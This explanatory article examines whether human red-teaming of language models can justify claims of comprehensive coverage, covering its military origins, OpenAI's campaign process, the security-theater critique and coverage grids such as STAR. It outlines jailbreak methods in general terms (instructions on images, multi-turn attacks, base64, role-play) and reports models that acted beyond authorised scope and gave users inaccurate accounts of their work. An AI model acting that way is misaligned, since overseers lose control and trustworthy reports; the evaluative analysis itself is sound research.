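# Whether human red-teaming can support claims of comprehensive coverage

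## What human red-teaming is and what a coverage claim says

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program that writes replies to users in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before releasing a model, the developer pays or invites people to try to get harmful output from it and fixes some of the problems they find. The developer also describes the exercise in a system card, which reports the tests it ran on the model. The term "red-teaming" alone means attacks by people, while attacks by software are usually called automated red-teaming.

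Most readers of a system card cannot repeat the tests. Red-teaming still reassures the public, governments and investors about new AI products, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). The paper adds that what counts as AI red-teaming "remains fuzzy". How much reassurance is justified depends on what the developer claims. A developer can prove that testers found nine flaws by listing them, but a claim that the testing was comprehensive is also about the flaws nobody found, and no list of findings can prove that.

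### From military planning to AI

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas behind red-teaming back centuries, to warfare and religion, and argues that the practice can verge on "security theater". As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for people who modelled Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States. The meaning had widened by 2003, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. The board counted stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates and outside advisers as red teams. One of its successful examples was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. The board judged the department's overall record "mixed at best", and members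 who had served on red teams recalled rarely receiving a clear statement of objective.

Computer security adopted the adversarial part. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security laboratory, founded such a group in 1996. Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* reports that, by around 2000, the group had spent two years attacking 35 information systems at their owners' invitation and had broken into, or devised a successful mock attack on, all of them. A typical team had three to eight members, and an attack took between a week and five months. This record gave owners of other systems of the period good reason to expect weaknesses too, but it doesn't show whether the team found all the weaknesses in any one of the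 35.

Security specialists distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing and security audits, though usage varies between providers. Sandia's *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for customers, recommends a penetration test for those who need to know whether and how someone can breach their security, and a security audit for those who need to know whether they comply with a standard. It reserves red-teaming for custom or critical systems that face capable or adaptive adversaries. A penetration tester starts by looking for vulnerabilities, whereas a red team first models a particular adversary and then looks for what that adversary would exploit.

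Brad Wood and Ruth Duggan of Sandia, who described their team's work on five research projects in *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit". Feffer and colleagues quote the remark and relay the reason for it, that people who mistake a red team for auditors may share less about possible vulnerabilities. A system owner who expects to be passed or failed has a motive to hide weaknesses.

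AI systems are also tested with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) regards as their key advantage over benchmarks. But a benchmark has a set list of questions and an audit has a set list of requirements, so a tester can truthfully report that the work is complete. A red team has no such end point unless someone defines one, and it usually stops when the time or money runs out. The official US catalogue of security controls, as quoted in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), nevertheless describes red-team exercises that "provide comprehensive assessments that reflect real-world conditions".

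AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security and changed its meaning. A computer security red team tries to break into a network, while an AI red team mostly types prompts, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to traditional red-teaming, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defined red-teaming more broadly, as any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that this definition wasn't limited to security and didn't require adversarial methods. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders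 and Actions*. An order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

### One campaign, step by step

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises a campaign, the paper's term for one exercise with a defined scope.

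Red-teaming starts with a threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what resources and access they have, and what they want to achieve. OpenAI's staff make the initial choice of areas to test, based on early evaluation results, expected new capabilities, past content problems and likely uses of the product. Ideally, each area comes with a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

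The company chooses recruits to suit those areas. For the language model GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and with bias in pictures. The recruits may then broaden or refine the list of areas, since they know their fields better than the staff do.

The company also has to decide which version of the model the testers may attack. An early version without safeguards gives them a first look at what the model can do, but it behaves differently from the product users will get. A nearly finished version lets them test the safeguards, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after release. Only the released product, which the public can already use, has every protection in place.

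Testers receive written instructions that describe the model and its safeguards, where to concentrate and how to record results. OpenAI leaves the instructions open when it is looking for unknown risks and fixes the domains and threat models in advance when it wants structured results. Testers with access to a programming interface (API) can send prompts by script, while those using a chat window work more like ordinary users. To attack the model, testers write prompts, read the replies and try again. They log the conversations with a category, a severity rating and notes on how they chose the rating.

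Staff then judge the outputs, deciding whether an existing company policy covers each one and, if so, whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they must either write a new one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Judging gets harder as models improve, because it takes more expertise to tell whether an advanced answer in a field such as biology is dangerous.

The last steps are reporting the findings and fixing the problems. Red-teamers working on the DALL-E systems found a category of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Other red-teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI added safeguards and automated checks to prevent this. OpenAI also uses red-teamers' prompts as seeds for automated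 tests that it can easily rerun on later models. It has disclosed details of the red-teaming for several major releases in its system cards.

These decisions also mean that a campaign does not test attackers the threat model omits, languages no recruit speaks, or the version of the system the company ships three months later. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the problem of later versions and write that red-teaming on its own "is not a panacea". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use also affect which risks a campaign covers.

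### Who does the attacking

What an hour of red-teaming covers varies with who does the testing and what access they have. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers, who are hired through online platforms for small tasks, had limited time and could reach the model only through an API. Some returned repeatedly to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so risks that are harder to provoke may have gone completely untested. Experts in fields such as national security, health care or law had looser limits on time and computing power, and explored their chosen risks in more detail. A few of them got a version of the model without its safeguards.

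Public events bring in far more people for a short time. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of attendees signed up for a competition to attack eight language models from various companies. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. CSET valued the event as public education, but warned that organisations define red-teaming so differently that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure.

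Automated red-teaming uses an AI model or a set of templates to generate attacks, and often a second program to grade the replies. It produces many more attacks than people could write, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that these attacks have tended either to repeat known strategies or to be new but ineffective.

### Five claims from one campaign

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant and hires 50 people to attack it for 20 hours each, or 1,000 hours in all. The threat model assumes a member of the public with an ordinary account who wants help with a serious crime. The testers type in English and log 4,000 conversations. In 12 of them, the assistant gives help it should have refused. The campaign and the wording of the claims in the table are invented. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

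| Claim | What the company might write | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "We found these 12 failures." | The 12 logged conversations |
| Effort | "Fifty people with this training, on ordinary accounts, worked 1,000 hours and found 12 failures." | Records of skill, access, hours and results, including the hours without success |
| Rate | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations end in such a failure, at 95 per cent confidence." | A random sample from a stated set of conversations, and reliable judging |
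| Listed-coverage | "We tested all 200 items on this published list of harms." | The list, a definition of "tested", and a record for each item |
| Comprehensive | "We examined all the ways the assistant could cause serious harm." | All of the listed-coverage evidence, plus grounds to believe that the list omits nothing serious |

The 12 conversations prove the finding claim, because one example is enough to show that a flaw exists. They don't show how much effort the search took. One gifted tester might have produced the same 12 in an afternoon, or a team of hundreds might have needed months. Hardware security provides a good example of an effort claim. SoS-VO's *DARPA Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened its secure hardware designs to outside attack, more than 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours and disclosed ten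 vulnerabilities. That is 1,300 hours per vulnerability, which indicates how hard the flaws were to find better than the count alone. The figure applies only to those researchers and designs, and a group with different skills might need much more or much less time.

An effort claim does not establish how often the assistant fails in use. Twelve failures in 4,000 conversations give an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent, but that rate describes only the testers' conversations, which they chose because they expected them to cause trouble. Ordinary users would probably meet failures less often, while a criminal who had learned one working method might succeed nearly every time. The 4,000 conversations are also not independent trials, since a tester who finds a method will reuse it. To support a claim about the failure rate in use, the company would have to define a population of conversations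 (such as those of its trial users in a given month), draw a random sample from it, and have competent judges read the sample.

Even a properly measured rate can leave a whole category of harm unexamined. If one conversation in a million concerns a particular weapon, a random sample of several thousand will almost certainly contain none. To address this, the company can draw up a list and test each item deliberately. With 200 items, the 1,000 hours allow five hours per item, provided that the testers spread their time evenly, which crowdworkers tend not to do without direction. The company must also state what it counts as a test, since five hours of expert attack and a single typed question could both be called one. A listed-coverage claim is broader than a rate claim but does not include one, because a company can test all 200 items without learning how often the assistant fails on any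 of them.

Coverage is the share of a stated space that a test has examined. Testing all 200 items on the list is full coverage of the list. A claim of comprehensive coverage is about the attack space, which is everything an attacker could try against the system, including long conversations, uploaded files, other languages, and the use of tools such as a web browser. The invented campaign tested only typed English. The company does not know how large the rest of the attack space is, so it cannot calculate what percentage it has covered. If it hired another 50 people, it would examine more of the space but still not know the total size.

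Even with a clean result on every listed item, the company still has no argument that the list is complete. If a tester finds a serious harm outside the list, the comprehensive claim is false. If no tester does, the harm may be absent, or 50 people typing in English for 20 hours each may have been poorly suited to finding it.

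## The argument that red-teaming risks being security theater

A team of 50 can honestly test a chat assistant for 1,000 hours and still leave the public more confident than the results justify. Critics call a measure "security theater" when it increases confidence without a matching increase in safety. Feffer and colleagues applied the term to AI red-teaming in 2024, though their conclusion is narrower than the term suggests.

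### What security theater means

The term "security theater" comes from Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security. According to Barry Popik, in *Security Theater*, it first appeared in Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), about countermeasures that provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality". Schneier thought the feeling had some value. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), he described the radio tags that some hospitals attach to newborn babies, which set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of the ward. There had been about 233 infant abductions in the United States in 22 years. He put the risk at 1 in 375,000 per baby, compared with a 1 in 145 chance of dying in infancy. He thought that hospitals used the tags mainly to calm parents, and he approved, because the parents' fear was far greater than the danger. He took a similar view of tamper-resistant seals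 on medicines, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe. But he added that politicians and companies usually use security theater to make people feel safer than they are.

Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) quotes a harsher definition from Schneier: measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example was a guard checking photo ID in an office building lobby. Under this definition, red-teaming is no longer security theater once testers find one real flaw and the company fixes it. The 2007 essay instead defines theater by its main purpose, so a measure that improves security somewhat can still count as theater.

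Schneier's defence of the hospital tags also depends on the known rate of abductions, which allowed him to call the parents' fear excessive. No comparable figure exists for serious harm from a language model that the public has not yet used. If a developer's red-teaming mainly reassures people, nobody can say whether it brings their level of fear closer to the actual risk or further from it.

### Six exercises, 104 papers and a public consultation

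Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew on three kinds of evidence. One was a set of six recent exercises they found in news stories and company reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on each of the first two versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. For each exercise, they asked how the organisers defined red-teaming, which version of the model the testers attacked, what threat model they used, who the testers were and what happened afterwards. They state that the six do not represent the full range of industry practice.

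They also sorted 104 research papers by method and by type of risk. People did the attacking and judging by hand in only 20. Another 42 added AI to that work, 14 used an algorithm that keeps altering a prompt until something goes wrong, and 28 targeted a particular part of the system, such as its handling of rare languages. Most of the research is therefore not about the human campaigns that developers describe in system cards.

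The third source was a set of public comments to NIST, which had asked for views on the red-teaming provisions of the 2023 executive order. Many commenters asked for a clearer definition of red-teaming. Even companies that had already red-teamed their own models wanted concrete guidance.

The six exercises had little in common. One of Anthropic's exercises investigated national security risks, but most organisers set a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and hoped that different testers would try different things. Some ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide what to test next. Crowdworkers and event attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and the attendees could complete only one. Two of the reports on expert teams mention red-teaming lasting six or seven months before release. Some of the early work that organisers called red-teaming was closer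 to open-ended exploration of what the model could do.

The organisers also differed in how much they made public. Those behind three of the six exercises published examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of these exercises, while the organisers of the other two published only examples. No organiser reported complete costs, and they had no common standard for what to report. Companies often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders could not judge whether the fixes had dealt with the problem. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision not to release the model.

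### The conclusion and its premises

Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theater. They allow that companies may use it effectively in private, and they report that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They recommend keeping red-teaming, giving it a clearer structure, and using it alongside audits and assessments of a system's wider effects.

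Their argument can be set out as four premises:

1. Companies and governments present red-teaming as an answer to concerns about AI safety in general.
2. The exercises differ so much that the word "red-teaming" gives little idea of what anyone tested.
3. Every exercise examines only some of the ways in which a model can cause harm.
4. The findings do not visibly stop releases, and outsiders often cannot tell what the company fixed.

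If all four are true, the public gets more reassurance from the word than the testing can support.

### Whether anyone claims a cure-all

Governments have given red-teaming a prominent place. The 2023 executive order mentioned it eight times and directed federal agencies to write procedures for it. Feffer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. People may consider red-teaming necessary, but neither the order nor the survey shows that anyone thought it would be enough to deal with every risk.

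OpenAI explicitly denies that red-teaming is a panacea on its own. Ahmad and colleagues cited the paper by Feffer and colleagues in support of this point and thanked Michael Feffer for his comments. They describe external red-teaming as one tool alongside automated attacks, benchmarks, third-party assessments and research on the effects of AI. They list public trust last among its benefits, after four uses in finding and measuring risks. By the company's account, reassurance is one purpose of red-teaming but not the main one, as Schneier's 2007 definition of security theater requires it to be.

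OpenAI's later policy relies even less on any single test. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated computing environments and monitoring of model behavior. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company describes automated red-teaming of its isolated environments, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with models they should have no contact with.

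The first premise is therefore a weak description of what OpenAI says, but a more plausible one of how other people understand the term. A regulator or customer who reads that a company red-teamed its model may ask no further questions, even if the company has acknowledged limitations in a technical paper. Feffer and colleagues direct much of their criticism at this public use of the term, which they think does more to calm regulators than to solve the problem.

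### Variety and partial coverage

The evidence that exercises differ is good, though the most recent of the six took place in 2023. Variety is not a fault in itself. OpenAI had good reason to recruit different people for GPT-4 and for an image generator. The difficulty is that a company that hired online workers for half an hour each and a company that worked with scientists for six months can both truthfully write that they red-teamed their model. Readers can only tell the two apart if each company makes an effort claim as well. (Whether two similar teams with the same instructions would find the same flaws is a separate matter.)

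Nobody in this debate disputes that each exercise covers only some risks. Feffer and colleagues note that a method that finds offensive replies may miss that a model will write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. Testers can't find some other problems through any conversation with the model. Feffer and colleagues mention its environmental impact and the risk that many organisations will make the same mistakes because they all rely on the same model.

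Red-teaming that covers only part of the attack space can't support a claim of comprehensive coverage, but partial coverage alone doesn't make it security theater. Even a small part of a vast attack space may contain flaws worth finding. Similarly, a doctor who listens only to a patient's heart has still done a real examination, which becomes misleading only if the doctor then declares the patient healthy.

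Red-teaming found harms in all six cases, which is also strong evidence against the charge that it is theater in Schneier's harsher sense. However, finding a flaw improves safety only once someone acts on it.

### Whether testing ever stops a release

Feffer and colleagues found that companies' public responses were muted even when outside researchers reported problems to them directly. Most of the reported vulnerabilities persisted. In one of the rare exceptions, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI changed the product and its terms of use, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

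None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence of security theater than it first appears. If a company can fix a flaw before launch, releasing the corrected model may be the right decision. The search was also more likely to find released models, because companies publish system cards for them. A model abandoned after red-teaming would probably have left little for the researchers to find.

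OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to postpone GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a counterexample. The company had planned to release the model, which could carry out long tasks with little supervision, the following month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that internal safety tests found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work.

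It is not publicly known whether human red-teamers contributed to the decision. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint does not mention human red-teamers either. People could have noticed the behaviour while working with the model, or a fixed set of automatically scored tasks could have revealed it. A comparison of two models on the same evaluations fits automated testing better, though it doesn't rule out human testing. The case shows that safety testing can stop a planned release, but it cannot be counted as a success for human red-teaming unless OpenAI discloses more.

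Other delays raise the same difficulty. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" abilities in cyberattack (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model in September but restricted the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

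OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes internal and external red-teaming before that release, followed by fixes and regression tests, which check that known jailbreaks no longer work. The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it despite the 8.5 per cent it failed to refuse, with other safeguards such as monitoring of high-risk users. Red-teaming contributed to the safeguards, but the published account does not attribute the delay to it.

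KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* says that Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public earlier in 2026 because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version several months later. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says that OpenAI also held back an early GPT model in 2019 as too dangerous. In both cases the stated concern was what the model could do, rather than that a tester had broken its safeguards.

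Holding back one version may also turn out to be only a delay. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Inaccurate reporting to users was one of the stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. A related weakness therefore did not prevent the later release, although the two results may come from different tests and so don't show that OpenAI lowered its standard.

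Safety testing has now stopped at least one release, but there is still no public case in which human red-teaming clearly did so. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a model, since its employer wants to sell it, while an external team may recommend this but lack the power to enforce it. They suggest that organisers state before the exercise how much risk they will accept. Ahmad and colleagues say that someone outside the company should set the thresholds. Without a threshold, a company can respond to any finding by making some repair and keeping its launch date.

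### From poor disclosure to poor testing

Much of the argument relies on what companies have published about their red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack full insight into industry red-teaming and that their analysis rests on disclosed details. If a system card omits how long testers worked, they may have worked for an afternoon or for six months, so a report with few details is poor evidence that the testing was limited.

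Companies also have legitimate reasons for keeping some results private. A description of a working jailbreak can help attackers, and Ahmad and colleagues count this among the risks of red-teaming itself. In the national security exercise, Anthropic withheld the specific findings because it considered them too sensitive. It had begun piloting a process for sharing vulnerabilities with selected parties instead.

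But this excuse covers only some of the missing information. Feffer and colleagues argue that a company could publish its costs at little risk, and that the figures would help others plan better exercises. They also want reports to identify important areas that the testers knowingly did not test. Doing this in full is harder, because a detailed list could also guide attackers, but a company could at least say that it did not test languages other than English or conversations beyond a certain length.

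Secrecy limits what outsiders can reasonably believe about a red-teaming campaign. Suppose one company runs an excellent campaign and another runs a careless one, and both publish the sentence "We conducted extensive red-teaming before release." Readers cannot tell the two campaigns apart from that sentence, so it should not make them more confident in one company than in the other. The excellent campaign may still have made its model safer, but the developer has not given the public a reason to believe so.

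The charge of security theater is strongest when companies report vaguely on their red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues warn that such reporting could reduce red-teaming to a stamp of approval, with companies saying that it took place but little about what testers found or staff fixed. A company can answer this charge without publishing dangerous prompts by reporting the effort, scope and number of findings, and explaining how it checked the fixes.

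### What counts as a failure, and of what system

Other critics focus on the questions that organisers must answer before an attack starts. In a 2023 policy brief for Data & Society, a research institute, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argued that red-teaming is not a "one-stop solution" to the harms of AI. According to Feffer and colleagues, the brief calls for concrete definitions of harm and for other evaluations alongside red-teaming.

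Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only harms on which people disagree, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 covered only harms that Feffer and colleagues regard as unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Judges who disagree about whether a reply is hateful will count different numbers of failures in the same conversations, so a company that reports "12 failures" must say what it counted as a failure.

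*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI red-teaming has focused too narrowly on flaws in individual models and neglected the larger systems in which people use them, including how models, users and their surroundings affect one another. It proposes that red teams examine the whole development process as well as the finished model. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also from 2025, discusses who takes part and argues for involving the public in more than tests of systems that companies have already built.

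Red-teaming the setting in which a model is used, as well as the model itself, would catch problems that a tester typing prompts into a chat window will miss. For example, a hospital might use a well-behaved model in a way that leads busy staff to stop checking its answers. But a red team that also has to consider the staff, the working routine and the other software has far more to examine and is less likely to cover it all.

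## What a test would have to cover to be comprehensive

Coverage is a fraction, so a claim about it must specify the total. A developer who claims to have covered 80 per cent of something should be able to describe the other 20 per cent. Programmers can do this for ordinary software, but with a language model the main difficulty is finding a useful unit to count.

### Lines of code and possible prompts

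Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests run. If a program has 10,000 lines and the tests execute 8,000 of them, line coverage is 80 per cent. A tool can list the 2,000 lines that no test reached, so that programmers can write tests for them.

Even full line coverage doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. A line that divides one number by another can pass a test that divides 6 by 2 and still fail when a user divides 6 by 0. But line coverage has a clear meaning, and any line that no test executed is known to be untested.

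Line coverage is almost useless for testing a language model. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and answering one harmless question executes nearly all of it. The reply depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out from those numbers which requests the model will refuse.

Testers sort inputs into categories and count the categories, because there are too many possible inputs for the percentage tested to be useful. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if only one in 10^50 made sense, 10^50 sensible messages would remain. Whether testers tried a million prompts or a billion, the percentage tested would be practically zero, whether the campaign was careless or excellent.

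### Full on one list, empty on another

Developers often measure coverage by category of harm, but they could equally measure it by attack method, language, conversation length, kind of attacker or setting of use. A campaign can cover one of these dimensions completely and another hardly at all.

Testers who type one direct question in English about each of 200 listed harms would cover every harm on the list but only one attack method. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but it often complied when they put the instructions on an image. Typed questions about all 200 harms would have made this model look much safer than it was.

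The length of a conversation matters too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which draws on the company's experience of testing, recommends judging whole conversations instead of single prompts. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Under Anthropic's method, the model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

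Cisco attacked 15 proprietary models from five companies, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for conversations. The exact figures depend on Cisco's choice of attacks, and Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. But the two tests also ranked the models differently, so a customer who used single prompts to choose the safest model might have picked the wrong one.

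For languages, the evidence is more reassuring. Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stage of training, which includes safety training, had used only English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports a similar result from EPFL, a Swiss university, where researchers tried to get AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers, to carry out 176 harmful tasks. The agents completed harmful tasks at similar rates in all seven languages tested. However, earlier studies had found that translating a prompt into a language with little training data could defeat a model's safeguards, so a developer still has to test a language to know whether it is weaker than English.

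A comprehensive test would have to include users who mean no harm, who are easy to overlook because the word "attacker" suggests bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues include ordinary users who run into harmful output by accident, and they consider this probably worse than the same output obtained by a jailbreak. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a loved one or who talked about harming themselves. A team that only tries to defeat safeguards would not have these conversations.

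How much damage a failure does depends on where the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model used for creative writing with the same model used to summarise patient records. An invented detail may improve a short story, but in a patient summary it could lead to the wrong treatment.

### A grid of 60,000 cells

A red team can cover every item on every list with relatively few conversations. Suppose a company lists 10 harms, 20 attack methods, 15 languages, 4 conversation lengths and 5 settings. Each conversation involves one item from each list, so 20 well-chosen conversations are enough to include every item at least once. The company could then truthfully report full coverage of all five lists.

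Those 20 conversations leave out nearly all of the 10 × 20 × 15 × 4 × 5 = 60,000 combinations. Each combination is a cell in a grid. One cell might hold requests for help with fraud, made through role-play, in Portuguese, over five messages, to a customer-service assistant.

Anthropic's 2022 dataset of 38,961 attacks was large for a human exercise, but spread over this grid it would average only 0.65 attacks per cell. Even if no two attacks fell in the same cell, 21,039 cells would be empty. If the attacks fell at random, about 31,000 would be empty, or just over half. With the same number of attacks, a team that worked only in English would average nearly ten in each of the 4,000 cells it could reach and leave the other 56,000 untested.

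Not every cell is worth testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may be unable to decode it, so testing that model with harmful requests in base64 would probably waste time, but a larger model may be able to. The same attack methods can therefore produce more cells worth testing when a company releases a more capable model, and the earlier model's coverage figure won't apply to the new one.

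The company also decides how finely to divide each list. If it merges its 15 languages into "English" and "other", the grid shrinks to 8,000 cells, and the same 38,961 attacks average almost five per cell, even though nobody has done any more testing. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningful only if the company publishes the grid with it. Ideally, the company would also choose the grid before seeing the results.

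### Whether an unbounded space can be covered

No red-teaming campaign can examine all the ways a system could cause serious harm, however it organizes its tests. Testers make a limited number of attempts, but an attacker can always make a conversation longer, combine two known tricks or invent a new one, so some attacks will always remain untried, and any of them might cause serious harm.

Tests can cover an unbounded space if someone can divide it into a limited number of groups and show that the system treats all the members of each group alike. For example, suppose a program reports whether a whole number is even by looking only at its last digit. Ten tests, one for each possible last digit, cover every whole number, because the tester knows that the program treats numbers with the same last digit, such as 14 and 3,094, in the same way.

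A grid divides the attack space into a limited number of groups, and a company with enough money could test every cell, but nobody can show that a language model responds the same way to everything in a cell. For example, a model might refuse to play a con artist training an apprentice but give the same instructions when asked to play a retired detective lecturing recruits, even though both requests are role-play about fraud. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt does produce harmful content, testers have little insight into why it worked or what else would work. Testers can't explain refusals any better.

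A single prompt may need more than one test, because a model can respond differently each time. When Microsoft's testers checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The rarer the failure a developer wants to rule out, the more attempts the test needs. But repeating similar attempts won't reveal much about a kind of role-play the testers never thought of.

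There is also reason to expect failures among the untested inputs. According to theoretical and experimental work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, if a model has any chance of producing an output, however small, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. The result does not establish how long the prompt must be or whether a real attacker would find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the realistic aim is to make attacks expensive.

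Testers can't achieve comprehensive coverage of current language models because they don't know which inputs a model treats alike, not because the attack space is too large.

### STAR: giving red-teamers a grid

Structured testing can still fix the more ordinary problem that people who choose their own attacks tend to choose similar ones. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google DeepMind by assigning each tester a randomly chosen combination of instructions. They argued that simply collecting more attacks is expensive and may only produce more examples of the same weakness.

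The instructions had up to five parts:

- a rule from the company's content policy for the tester to make the model break
- how hard to push, at one of three levels
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The groups came from four labels for race, three for gender and eight combinations of the two. A tester might have to push as hard as possible for access to something dangerous while posing as a user who only wanted to understand the subject.

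In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models, averaging about 16 turns. Two other people then rated whether the model had broken a rule in each conversation, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their rating. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For attacks on a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group.

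The method spread attacks fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the researchers could not recruit enough participants. The even spread allowed them to find that some combinations of race and gender made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither race nor gender did alone. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A test that covered every race and every gender, but not the combinations, could easily have missed this.

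The results also depended on who judged the replies. Raters from the targeted group found a broken rule in 45 per cent of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. The figure for raters from outside the group is 30 per cent in the paper's text but 39 per cent in its table of results. The difference was clear only for hate speech, where the table lists 50 per cent for raters from the targeted group and 41 per cent for the others. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

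To compare STAR with earlier work, Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations by similarity into 20 themes. They included samples from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 dataset and the 2023 DEF CON event, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table gives the percentage of each sample in six of the themes, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
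|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
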